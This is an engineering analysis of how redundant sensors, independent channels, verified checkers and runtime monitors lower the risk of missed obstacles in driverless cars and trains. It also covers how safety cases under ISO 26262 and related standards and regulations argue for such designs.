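An extra sensor lowers risk only if the vehicle responds correctly when that sensor's evidence conflicts with evidence from the other sensors. In feature-level fusion, the response depends on learned weights that developers can't easily inspect. Other designs handle conflicts outside the network, with a second complete driving system, a simple checker, or a monitor that slows the car in bad conditions. Developers can add most of these to a fused network without losing its accuracy.

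### Two channels that can each drive

Mobileye builds one channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar. Each channel produces a complete model of the surroundings, and the camera channel can drive the car alone. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) calls the two channels "two completely separate self-driving systems". The company's *True Redundancy* contrasts this design with complementary sensors, where cameras detect some parts of the scene, radar or lidar detect others, and software combines the results into one model. If a complementary sensor fails, part of that model goes missing.

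Developers can test separate channels one at a time to the extent that the channels fail independently. Weast assumes that each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, which he equates to driving two hours a day for ten years (it is closer to fourteen). He concludes that a car with both channels would be 10,000 times safer than a human driver. But his own figures, one joint failure in 100 million hours for the car and one injury accident in 50,000 hours for people, give a factor of 2,000. Even that factor compares only the car's sensing failures with human accidents from all causes.

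Separating the channels also reduces accuracy. Neither channel can use weak evidence from the other, so both may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat whom a fused network would have detected. Radar and lidar do not record the colour of a traffic light, so the car has only one channel that can identify it, however many sensors it carries. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, it is doubtful that developers can build diverse channels of comparable quality, and the worst channel often determines how the whole system behaves.

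When two channels disagree, there is no majority. The "any channel" rule resolves the disagreement but causes more false alarms. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, raised the same objection in 2025, saying that braking whenever any one of three sensors triggers it triples the probability of unnecessary braking.

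BMW's Personal Pilot L3, the traffic-jam system from the earlier voting example, combines fusion with separate channels. According to Werling and colleagues, a "comfort channel" uses a fusion of all the sensors for ordinary driving. Each sensor channel also calculates its own safety constraint, such as a minimum distance. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback path. One faulty channel therefore cannot trigger the switch by itself, and if the fused network misses something, the miss is dangerous only if this vote fails too.

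If the vote has a miss rate of 0.03 percent, the combination's miss rate is at most 0.03 percent, however poor the fused network is. Multiplying the two miss rates would give a much lower figure, but the vote and the network use the same sensors, so their misses are unlikely to be independent.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake. Many driving decisions have more than two possible answers. Mobileye gives the example of three systems that suggest turning left, turning right and going straight, which leaves no majority. The company's solution has a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. Mobileye illustrates the decision rule with the position of the lane:

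1. The primary predicts where the lane is.
2. The guardian checks whether this prediction is valid.
3. If the guardian accepts it, the car uses the primary's prediction. Otherwise, it uses the fallback's separate prediction.

Mobileye states that if the three systems fail independently, each with a probability of at most ε, the combination has an error of order ε², as a majority vote does. A short calculation shows why. Let p, g and f be the failure probabilities of the primary, guardian and fallback. The car ends up with a wrong answer in three cases:

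- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability p × g.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, with probability (1 − p) × g × f.
- The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects it, but the fallback is wrong too, with probability p × (1 − g) × f.

If all three probabilities equal ε, the sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, exactly the formula for "two of three".

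The guardian's two kinds of error may have very different rates. A guardian that often rejects right answers helps only if the fallback is good. Suppose the primary is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and the fallback once in 100, and the guardian accepts one in 1,000 of the primary's wrong answers. If it also rejects one in 1,000 of the right answers, the car gets a wrong answer about once in 90,000 decisions, a ninth as often as with the primary alone. If it rejects one right answer in 100, the car gets a wrong answer once in 9,900 decisions, slightly more often than without a guardian.

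The guardian also has to make different mistakes from the primary. Suppose both rely on the same camera, and the guardian accepts one in ten of the primary's wrong answers instead of one in 1,000. The error rate in the better of the two examples then nearly doubles, to one in 48,000.

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), which announced the paper on this safety architecture, requires a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this insufficient because human statistics include drunk and careless driving. They also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risks and its provider to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable. In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for driverless vehicles, according to Mobileye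 (2026). The recommendation concerns the company's processes and does not replace measurements of how often the primary, guardian and fallback fail together.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes another way to choose between channels. Its software predicts the risk of each channel's planned path over the next few seconds and switches when another channel has a safer one. In simulated tests with perception faults, adding a third channel clearly increased the car's ability to keep driving, even though that channel had limited capabilities. In one test, a fallback channel braked to make room for a merging vehicle, and the primary channel could then continue safely.

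In the same tests, a car that relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances and speeds, braked at 8 metres per second squared. That is close to an emergency stop and dangerous if another car is following closely. The three-channel design braked that hard in only one of the test situations, and only at speeds above 10 metres per second. An extra channel can therefore reduce the harm from interventions as well as the number of misses, although these results come from a small set of simulated faults.

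### A simple checker for a complex driver

Developers can check a driving system with a program small enough to verify, instead of building a second driving system. Verification takes a lot of work. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years to verify. They think current methods can't verify large perception networks, partly because nobody can write down exactly what such a network should do.

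Chow and colleagues want a checker to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions under a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional checker can't meet all three goals, because avoiding both misses and false alarms takes sophisticated perception, which makes the checker too complex to verify. For example, a simple lidar checker might brake if 10 percent of its points are too close. Snowflakes could then stop the car on an empty road, and the checker could still miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10 percent of the points. A threshold of 90 percent would prevent many false alarms but miss even more obstacles.

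Their solution is to have the main system prove to the checker that its next action is safe. The main system selects lidar points and sends them to the checker in a "certificate". The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the main system cannot invent or alter points. Each point is evidence of a clear line from the lidar to the place where the pulse was reflected. If the points lie beyond the stopping distance and cover the whole lane without large gaps, no large obstacle is in the way.

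The checker only has to measure the gaps between points. One setting ruled out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres and wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres. At the longer distance, it could exclude a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting would exclude smaller obstacles but require more points and computing time.

Chow and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale car, using falling confetti to represent snow. The main system filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the remaining points when the lane was clear. They then made the main system wrongly filter out plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left a gap in the certificate, so the checker rejected it and stopped the car. The checker had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the main system's lidar software, which did not even include a neural network.

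A second sensor can strengthen the certificate, the evidence that a checker uses to verify a perception result. A camera may mistake a band of sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane marking, so Chow and colleagues added lidar points to the certificate to show that the supposed markings lie on the ground. In their test, tape on a raised platform looked like a lane line in the camera image, but the checker rejected it when using both camera and lidar data.

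The evaluation demonstrates the principle but gives no error rates for road traffic. The lidar checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and the camera-only lane checker rejected correct lane lines when the paint was faded or hidden by other cars. The checker also does not protect against faults in the parts it relies on. If a parking barrier fits between two lidar beams, neither the main system nor the checker receives any lidar points from it. The main system also calculates the position of the ground, and an error in that calculation can cause errors in the combined checker.

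In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues instead analyse a complete lidar detector that uses geometry rather than a neural network. It follows each column of lidar points upwards from the road and reports an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than a set angle (10 degrees in their tests). They prove under which conditions it will detect an obstacle of a given height at a given distance.

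For example, suppose a lidar is 2.18 metres above the road, its beams are 0.32 degrees apart, and an upright obstacle stands 40 metres ahead. One beam might hit the road at 37.9 metres and the next might hit the obstacle 10 centimetres above the ground. The line between those points rises at about 3 degrees, which could be an ordinary slope. The next beam up reaches the obstacle's position 33 centimetres above the ground. If the obstacle is tall enough to reflect that beam, the line between the upper two points is vertical and the detector reports an obstacle. The detector would therefore miss a 20-centimetre obstacle here but detect a 35-centimetre one.

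Bansal and colleagues calculate that, with the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the detector finds every obstacle taller than half a metre within 75 metres, if their assumptions hold. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 98 kilometres an hour, so that is its speed limit. A proven detection range therefore supports a definite safety claim, which an average accuracy score does not.

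Bansal and colleagues also tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from that dataset. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, the automatic evaluation counted 163 as missed. The researchers inspected these and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or in the wrong place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes. They concluded that there were no real misses.

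Even if every judgement was correct, zero misses in 7,565 independent cases would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. Many of these cases are consecutive views of the same vehicles, so the statistical evidence is weaker than that. The proof is stronger evidence, but it does not cover rain, fog, dust or surfaces that return no echo. Bansal and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so the test does not show how often a car with this checker would brake unnecessarily.

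*SafetyNet* (2021) illustrates a possible drawback of checkers, though for a learned planner rather than a sensor. A layer of simple rules replaced the planned path if, for example, the path left the road or came too close to another vehicle. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent, but cases of overly passive driving rose by 29.5 percent. Such a layer checks the path against detected objects, so it cannot prevent a collision with an object that perception has missed.

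### Monitors that compare sensors

A monitor can also compare the channels while the car is driving. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024), a camera and a lidar camera each have their own neural network, and the monitor compares the two lists of objects. It ignores objects outside a safety zone whose size depends on speed and steering. Inside the zone, each object on one list needs a match on the other with a similar class, size and distance. If an object has no match, the monitor reports an inconsistency, and the car should then switch to a more limited way of driving.

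In tests with a stationary model car, the monitor correctly reported a wooden dummy that only one sensor had detected, accepted a traffic light that both had detected, and ignored a dummy outside the zone. These three static scenes show that the program works as intended, but they don't provide error rates. The two channels also use the same type of detector and take their distances from the lidar camera, so an error in those distances would affect both lists and might go unnoticed.

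The monitor counts two empty lists as consistent, so it gives no warning of the joint misses that matter most. A car that brakes at every disagreement misses the same obstacles as under the "any channel" rule, but brakes more often, because two correct detections with different classes or distances also count as a disagreement. The monitor improves on that rule only if the car responds more gently, for instance by slowing down while it collects more evidence.

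Disagreement between two channels shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. With three channels, the odd one out is probably at fault, unless the other two share a mistake. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) develops a framework for monitoring whole perception systems and diagnosing their faults. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a fallback perception path without neural networks. The car first tries to switch between its neural perception components and can then use the fallback, which could help with errors that all the networks have learned from the same training data.

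Other monitors predict that a sensor is failing and reduce its influence, much as a gate does inside a fused network. The car in the earlier example missed about 400 obstacles per million when it used a "two of three" vote and one sensor was blind in 20 percent of encounters. If a monitor detects the blind sensor and allows either of the other two to trigger the brakes, misses fall to about 3 per million.

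However, if each sensor gives a false alarm in one of 1,000 encounters without an obstacle, false alarms rise from about 3 to about 400 per million. The car can limit the harm by driving more slowly while a sensor is unavailable. If the monitor fails to detect one blind period in ten, the car misses about 43 obstacles per million instead of 3, and more than 90% of these misses happen during the undetected blind periods.

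### Slowing down or stopping in bad conditions

Comparing sensors does not help when conditions degrade all of them at once. A condition monitor checks for conditions that cause joint misses, such as fog or a dirty windscreen, and makes the car slow down, stop or hand over to a driver. In the earlier example of two channels whose bad conditions coincide, each channel misses 18.1 percent of obstacles in the worst 5 percent of encounters and 0.1 percent in the rest, so responding to that worst 5 percent can be very effective.

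Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the bad encounters, and suppose that every encounter it catches becomes safe. Bad encounters then make up only 0.5 percent of the total instead of 5 percent, and the joint miss rate is

0.005 × 0.181² + 0.95 × 0.001² = 0.000165,

or about 0.016 percent, compared with 0.16 percent without the monitor. The table shows how the result depends on the monitor and the number of channels.

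| Bad encounters caught | Missed with one channel | Missed with two channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 0.016% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 0.0017% |
| All | 0.095% | 0.0001% |

A single channel with a monitor that catches 90 percent of bad encounters does almost as well as two channels without a monitor, so a camera-only car can benefit from a condition monitor too. With one channel, however, improving the monitor further soon stops helping because the misses in good conditions remain. Two channels almost eliminate those misses, so catching more of the bad encounters keeps lowering the risk. To get the same tenfold improvement from better detectors alone, developers would have to cut each channel's miss rate in bad conditions from 18.1 to about 5.7 percent.

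The assumption that every caught encounter becomes safe is optimistic. If one in ten of the joint misses in caught encounters still led to danger, for example because the car was already too close to stop, the rate would nearly double, to 0.031 percent.

The monitor might also miss the encounters that are hardest for the detectors. Suppose each channel misses 50 percent of obstacles in the worst tenth of the bad encounters and 14.6 percent in the other nine tenths, so the average is still 18.1 percent. Without a monitor, the joint miss rate is 0.22 percent. If the monitor catches all of the other nine tenths but none of the worst tenth, the rate falls only to 0.13 percent. Testers therefore need to measure how often the monitor and the detectors fail together, just as they do for two sensors.

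False alarms make the car slow or stop when it could have continued. If the monitor in the example wrongly intervened in 2 percent of good encounters, it would intervene in 6.4 percent of all encounters, and about three in ten interventions would be unnecessary. On a motorway, an unnecessary stop may be more dangerous than the conditions the monitor wrongly reported.

The intervention must also come early enough. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car in the earlier examples needs 78 metres to stop. If fog reduces the distance at which it detects obstacles to 40 metres, it has to slow to about 69 kilometres an hour. Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes more than four seconds and about 100 metres, so a monitor that detects the fog only once the car is inside it leaves too little time for gentle braking.

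*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) builds this requirement into the planner. Before each action, the planner checks that a fallback manoeuvre can still bring the vehicle into a safe state within a fixed number of steps, allowing for a specified amount of perception error. If the error exceeds that amount, perception counts as unreliable, and the monitor should trigger the fallback. Allowing for more error should trigger the fallback less often, but the planner then has to keep more distance in ordinary driving.

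An experiment with a simulated aircraft gives some evidence of how much slowing down helps. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a neural network steers the aircraft along a runway using camera images, and a fallback controller reduces the speed when a failure detector raises an alarm. Slowing down lowered the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.75 to 14.83 percent, a reduction of 42 percent. The extra software also slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 updates a second.

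### A precedent from freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the risk for a driverless freight train that combines redundant detectors with automatic stopping. It sets a limit of one missed obstacle in ten million hours, which is less strict than the limit for a passenger train because a freight train collision endangers fewer people.

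The basic module has two camera channels with separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both report one at different distances, the module uses the shorter distance. If the channels disagree for long, it signals a fault.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, a module misses

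0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percent. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images per day, this gives one dangerous miss in about 7,500 hours. Their paper lists a rate about half as high, which does not match its own inputs, but either figure is far above the limit.

They therefore combine three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. It misses an obstacle only if all six channels do, which gives

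(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

or one miss in 2.9 billion hours. This is almost 300 times better than the limit, although each channel misses one obstacle in 25 and all the sensors are cameras.

The result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. To stay within the limit, all six may miss the same obstacle no more than about once in 830,000 obstacles. Since each channel misses 4 percent, at most one in 33,000 of its misses may have a cause that makes the other five miss too. In the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, all five letter-reading networks were wrong together in nearly half of the cases in which a typical one was wrong. Conventional image processing probably makes more varied mistakes than similar networks do, but the shared fraction would have to fall from nearly half to at most one in 33,000.

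Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence that identifies the pixels each channel used for its answer and checks statistically whether the two sets are related. But channels that rely on different pixels may still both miss a dark object at dusk. The test would also need to include a very large number of misses to rule out a shared cause as rare as one in 33,000 misses.

The assessment treats weather separately. Fog, snow and sandstorms affect every camera, so Gleirscher and colleagues assume that at least one of a module's two channels detects that its images are degraded and triggers an emergency stop. The design therefore needs a condition monitor as well as redundant detectors. Partial fog that hides only distant obstacles may be harder to detect than the featureless images the paper describes.

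The six channels also make false alarms more common, which the calculation leaves out. If each channel independently gave one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the train would stop needlessly about once a week. A freight train can tolerate needless stops better than a car can, because the signalling system keeps other trains at a distance, whereas a car often has another vehicle close behind it. The comparison with cars is also limited by speed, because Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, restrict the approach to trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres an hour. They consider convincing proof of safety for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible at present.

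### Parts that all channels share

Even channels with different sensors usually share a clock, a power supply, a computer or a planner. In Weast's example, independent failures disable both channels once in 100 million hours. If one power supply feeds both and fails once in a million hours, the car loses both channels about once in 990,000 hours. The power supply causes 99 percent of these joint failures, so better sensors would hardly change how often both channels fail.

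A clock or calibration error is harder to notice than a power loss, because the data still look normal. If the camera's clock is a tenth of a second behind the lidar's, a car crossing at 15 metres per second appears in two places 1.5 metres apart. A voting program may treat the two positions as two objects, and a comparison monitor may raise a false alarm.

The table compares the designs by how they settle disagreements, what causes their false alarms, and which shared parts can defeat them.

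| Design | Response to disagreement | Main source of false alarms | Shared parts that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate camera and radar-lidar channels | A fixed voting rule | Either channel, if one report is enough to brake | Clock, power supply, computer, planner |
| Primary, guardian and fallback | The guardian's verdict decides | Wrong rejections by the guardian | Sensors or training data common to the primary and guardian; the planner, if all three only perceive |
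| Simple checker using lidar | The checker can block the action | Harmless objects, heavy snow | The lidar and its calibration, the ground estimate, the brakes |
| Monitor that compares sensors | An alarm, then slower driving or a stop | Mismatched positions and classes | Clock, calibration, a common detector or distance source |
| Monitor that reweights sensors | The sensor judged healthy has more influence | A healthy sensor judged faulty, or fewer sensors needed to brake | Self-test software, power supply, weather that affects every sensor |
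| Condition monitor | None needed; the car slows for every channel | Good conditions mistaken for bad ones | A dirty window in front of both monitor and detectors, the planner, the brakes |

A shared planner limits the benefit of any improvement in perception. Suppose a single channel misses one hazard in 10,000 and the planner has the failure rates from the earlier experiment in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. A second channel that removed every miss would reduce accidents by only 9 percent. If the planner failed ten times as often after correct detections, as is assumed in other runs, the reduction would be 1 percent.

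A fallback with its own planner, as in *The Safety Shell*, can prevent some of the remaining accidents. Both planners would still command the same brakes and steering unless the manufacturer duplicates those too.

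## What must a safety case for a multi-sensor vehicle show?

A manufacturer that adds channels, checkers or monitors to a driverless car has to convince an assessor that they lower the risk. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl build such arguments from claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers divide a broad claim, such as "the car is adequately safe", into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. They justify each step with a side claim. For instance, if an argument multiplies the miss rates of two channels, the side claim is that the channels fail independently.

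### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how easily people could prevent it. These grades determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer has to specify, develop and test the parts involved. An undetected pedestrian would probably rate level D in a driverless city car, because the harm can be fatal, pedestrians are common and nobody is at the wheel.

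Level D is difficult and expensive to achieve, so the standard lets developers split a requirement between two redundant elements. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, or one at C and one at A. For example, a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel could each have a level B requirement to brake for pedestrians. Each element must meet the original requirement alone. A camera that finds pedestrians and a radar that only measures their speed would not qualify, because the radar cannot replace the camera.

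The voting rule determines which requirements the developer can split between channels. Under the "any channel" rule, either channel on its own can brake for a pedestrian, so the two can share that requirement. But either can also brake unnecessarily, so both must meet the requirement against unnecessary braking at its full level. The "all channels" rule reverses which requirement they can share. Under the "two of three" rule, one faulty channel cannot cause missed or unnecessary braking, but the program that counts the votes must still meet both requirements at their full level.

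The developer must also show, through an analysis of dependent failures, that the two elements are sufficiently independent. The analysis covers cascading failures, such as a short circuit in the radar that cuts power to the camera, and common causes, such as water entering both housings. Engineers look for shared power supplies, clocks, data, mounting points, component types and software, and remove each dependence or limit its effects. The standard does not permit the lower levels without this analysis.

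Suppose the hardware of each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and the car tests both channels before every one-hour trip. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same trip once in ten billion hours. If 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in ten million hours. That is ten times the limit ISO 26262 usually sets for random hardware failures at level D, which is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. This target applies to the two channels together, even when the safety requirement is split between them.

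A learned detector has no comparable check. A network that misses a pedestrian in a clear image has not malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262, and a level B development process does not guarantee any particular miss rate. Two channels could both meet level B and still each miss 1 percent of pedestrians.

Dependent-failure analysis also suits hardware better than learned detectors. Engineers can trace every cable and give each channel its own power supply, but the earlier experiments with programs and networks suggest that separately built detectors can still do poorly on the same scenes. Separate channels are therefore a sound way to protect against a failed power supply, but weak support for a claim about how often the detectors miss the same object.

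### Standards for learned perception

ISO 21448, first published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Engineers identify the limits of each sensor and algorithm, then look for conditions in which those limits make the car behave dangerously. For example, a camera needs contrast, which a low sun behind a pedestrian can remove. The manufacturer can respond by improving the detector, adding a sensor or keeping the car off the road in such conditions. The manufacturer then sets a maximum for the remaining risk and tests whether the car stays within it.

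When a vehicle has several channels, engineers also have to examine combinations of conditions. A street with parked cars at night is hard for both camera and radar, so it needs its own tests even if the car does well on dark empty streets and on crowded streets by day.

ISO 21448 also distinguishes between dangerous scenarios that engineers know and those they have yet to discover. Besides helping on the road, a second sensor can help engineers discover unknown scenarios during development. When the lidar detects a pedestrian whom the camera missed, the recording may reveal an unknown weakness. A pedestrian whom both sensors missed goes unnoticed unless a person or a separate reference system finds them.

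According to Aslam and colleagues, both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume complete requirements, which learned perception does not have. Developers cannot write down everything a pedestrian may look like, so they supply examples instead. The objection is weaker against ISO 21448, which explicitly treats gaps in the specification as a source of danger, although listing possible gaps does not show that a training set has none.

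Three later documents address parts of this problem.

| Document | Edition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Safety requirements for AI components, including their training and test data, analysis of their errors, and monitoring in use |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First edition, 2025 | Design, verification and validation of the whole automated vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with independent assessment and measurements in service |

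"PAS" stands for publicly available specification and "TS" for technical specification. ISO can publish either with less agreement than a full international standard requires. UL 4600 is an American standard. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

For a multi-sensor car, ISO/PAS 8800 raises the question of whether the camera and lidar networks learned from the same labels. ISO/TS 5083 extends the analysis to the planner, the brakes and the car's response when a sensor fails. UL 4600 requires measurements that can reveal when a safety claim no longer holds. For example, a manufacturer could record how often the lidar finds a pedestrian before the camera does, and investigate if the rate doubles after a software update. Bloomfield and colleagues cite UL 4600 as an approach that sets goals but leaves open how to meet them.

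### Does any law require more than one kind of sensor?

European Union law does not require a particular kind or number of sensors for driverless cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to describe the sensors and their installation, and sets performance levels. In urban and rural driving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, the car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 kilometres an hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour.

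The regulation also requires the car to detect darkness, rain, snow and fog, and to stop safely when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. The manufacturer of a camera-only car can therefore exclude fog from this domain instead of adding radar, but must show that the car detects fog in time to stop safely.

The Commission's 2022 regulation mentions redundancy and diversity only as possible design provisions. A manufacturer that relies on a backup or a different kind of system must explain how the car switches to it, what level of redundancy it provides and where its limits are. The approval authority must also check how the car reacts to a fault in any individual unit. Each additional sensor therefore requires more documentation and testing.

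The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds rules for automated parking at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path and may use sensors installed in the car park to do so.

The United Nations rules rely even less on fixed performance levels. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving, which *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes as technology-neutral. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft emphasised a safety case instead of a single performance figure. A meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs says the draft relies more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

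Countries that take part still have to decide how to incorporate the Global Technical Regulation into their own law. A companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notification of that regulation is dated 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. Guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide was still a draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

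In the United States, no federal rule requires a driverless car to have more than one type of sensor. The federal standard for automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, includes tests with pedestrians in the dark but leaves the choice of sensors to manufacturers. The road safety regulator NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026), but this request created no new duties.

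China's rules are less clear about whether cars must have lidar. A mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). In *China accelerates progress on L2 mandatory standards* (2025), the lidar manufacturer RoboSense announced that a draft of this standard "formally incorporates LiDAR". But the draft could include lidar without requiring it in every car, and RoboSense would benefit from such a requirement.

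A separate Chinese standard covers cars that drive themselves, with or without a driver ready to take over. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*. Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, found no lidar requirement in the June draft, despite online reports that the standard would include one. There is no good evidence that either final standard requires a second type of sensor, although a late change to the text is possible.

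### A sample argument for a camera-only car

Suppose a driverless taxi operates in a city at up to 60 kilometres an hour, day and night, in dry weather and rain. Its manufacturer claims that it detects pedestrians in time. The manufacturer can make this claim measurable by starting from the 2022 EU regulation's indicative limit of one death in ten million hours and allocating a tenth of it to late detection of pedestrians.

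Suppose also that the taxi has to brake for a pedestrian once in ten hours, that one late detection in ten leads to a collision, and that one such collision in ten is fatal. The permitted share of late detections is then

10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000 encounters. These figures are only illustrative, and a real safety case would need traffic recordings and crash statistics to support them.

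If the taxi takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 5 kilometres an hour moves 2.6 metres. The taxi may therefore have to detect her and predict her path while she is still on the pavement, so a test that only includes pedestrians already in the lane would be too easy.

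The argument for a camera-only taxi could rest on six claims:

1. **The required distance is correct.** Evidence includes braking tests on wet and dry roads and measurements of every delay between the camera and the brakes.
2. **The camera provides usable images in all permitted conditions.** The manufacturer tests it with dark clothing at night, oncoming headlights, low sun and drops on the lens.
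3. **The network and tracker report the pedestrian in time in all but one of 100,000 encounters.** Direct proof with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 representative encounters without a late detection.
4. **The tests represent the city and its people.** Evidence includes records of where and when the taxi drives, as well as separate checks of the labels for children, wheelchair users and people who are partly hidden.
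5. **The taxi recognises when its camera can no longer see well enough.** Tests with dirt and sudden fog show how often it notices and whether it slows down early enough.
6. **A single hardware fault does not leave it blind.** Evidence includes the dependent-failure analysis and tests that disconnect cameras, computers and power supplies.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend looking for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument. Some contradict a claim directly. For example, several late detections would contradict the third claim. Others weaken the link between a claim and its evidence, such as test labels that omit wheelchair users. A test car can carry lidar as a separate reference to find such omissions, even if the taxi has only cameras.

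### What changes with three sensors?

Now suppose the taxi has separate camera, lidar and radar channels and brakes when two of them report a pedestrian. The table shows how the argument changes.

| Claim | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The camera works in all permitted conditions | Drops out; enough channels must work in each condition instead | Tests of every channel in each condition |
| One detector is late in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters | Drops out; each channel may be late in 1 in 550 if errors are independent | About 1,600 encounters per channel without a late detection |
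| The distance, tests, condition monitor and fault responses are adequate | Remains | As before, plus tests of the added sensors and the voting program |
| The channels fail independently | New | Dependent-failure analysis, joint misses in each condition, separate training data and labels |
| The sensors agree on position and time | New | Calibration and clock tests, including after heat, vibration and small impacts |
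| Every disagreement leads to a safe response | New | Tests of each combination of outputs, false alarm rates on the road |

If each channel is late with probability p, the vote is late with a probability of about 3p². To keep the vote from being late more than one time in 100,000, each channel can be late at most about one time in 550.

Most of the saving in test encounters depends on the channels failing independently. If the error correlation between each pair of channels is 0.01, the vote stays within the target when each channel has at most one late detection in about 3,100 encounters. Demonstrating that rate takes about 9,300 successful encounters per channel. The earlier calculation showed that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. The manufacturer therefore also needs to look for joint misses in the worst conditions and reduce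 what the channels share.

Voting also requires enough working channels. If the camera cannot detect pedestrians in the dark and the lidar and radar are each late once in 550 encounters, the vote is late in about one encounter in 275, more than 360 times the permitted rate. The manufacturer then has to justify a different voting rule for the night, use better channels or keep the taxi off dark roads.

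Alignment errors can use up the tolerance for matching detections even when every sensor works. Suppose the voting program matches detections within 2 metres of each other. At 32 metres, an angular error of one degree and a clock error of a tenth of a second together shift a detection by about 1.8 metres, which leaves only about 0.2 metres for errors in the detectors themselves. The safety case therefore needs a limit for the combined error, as well as separate limits for clocks and mountings.

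A trial with an automated golf cart shows why simulation is not enough to support these claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a cart with a camera network and a lidar monitor that was meant to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed such an obstacle or measured its distance poorly, but this did not happen in the fully virtual tests. The simulator also introduced delays of its own, which accumulated because it could process only about 57 seconds of data per minute.

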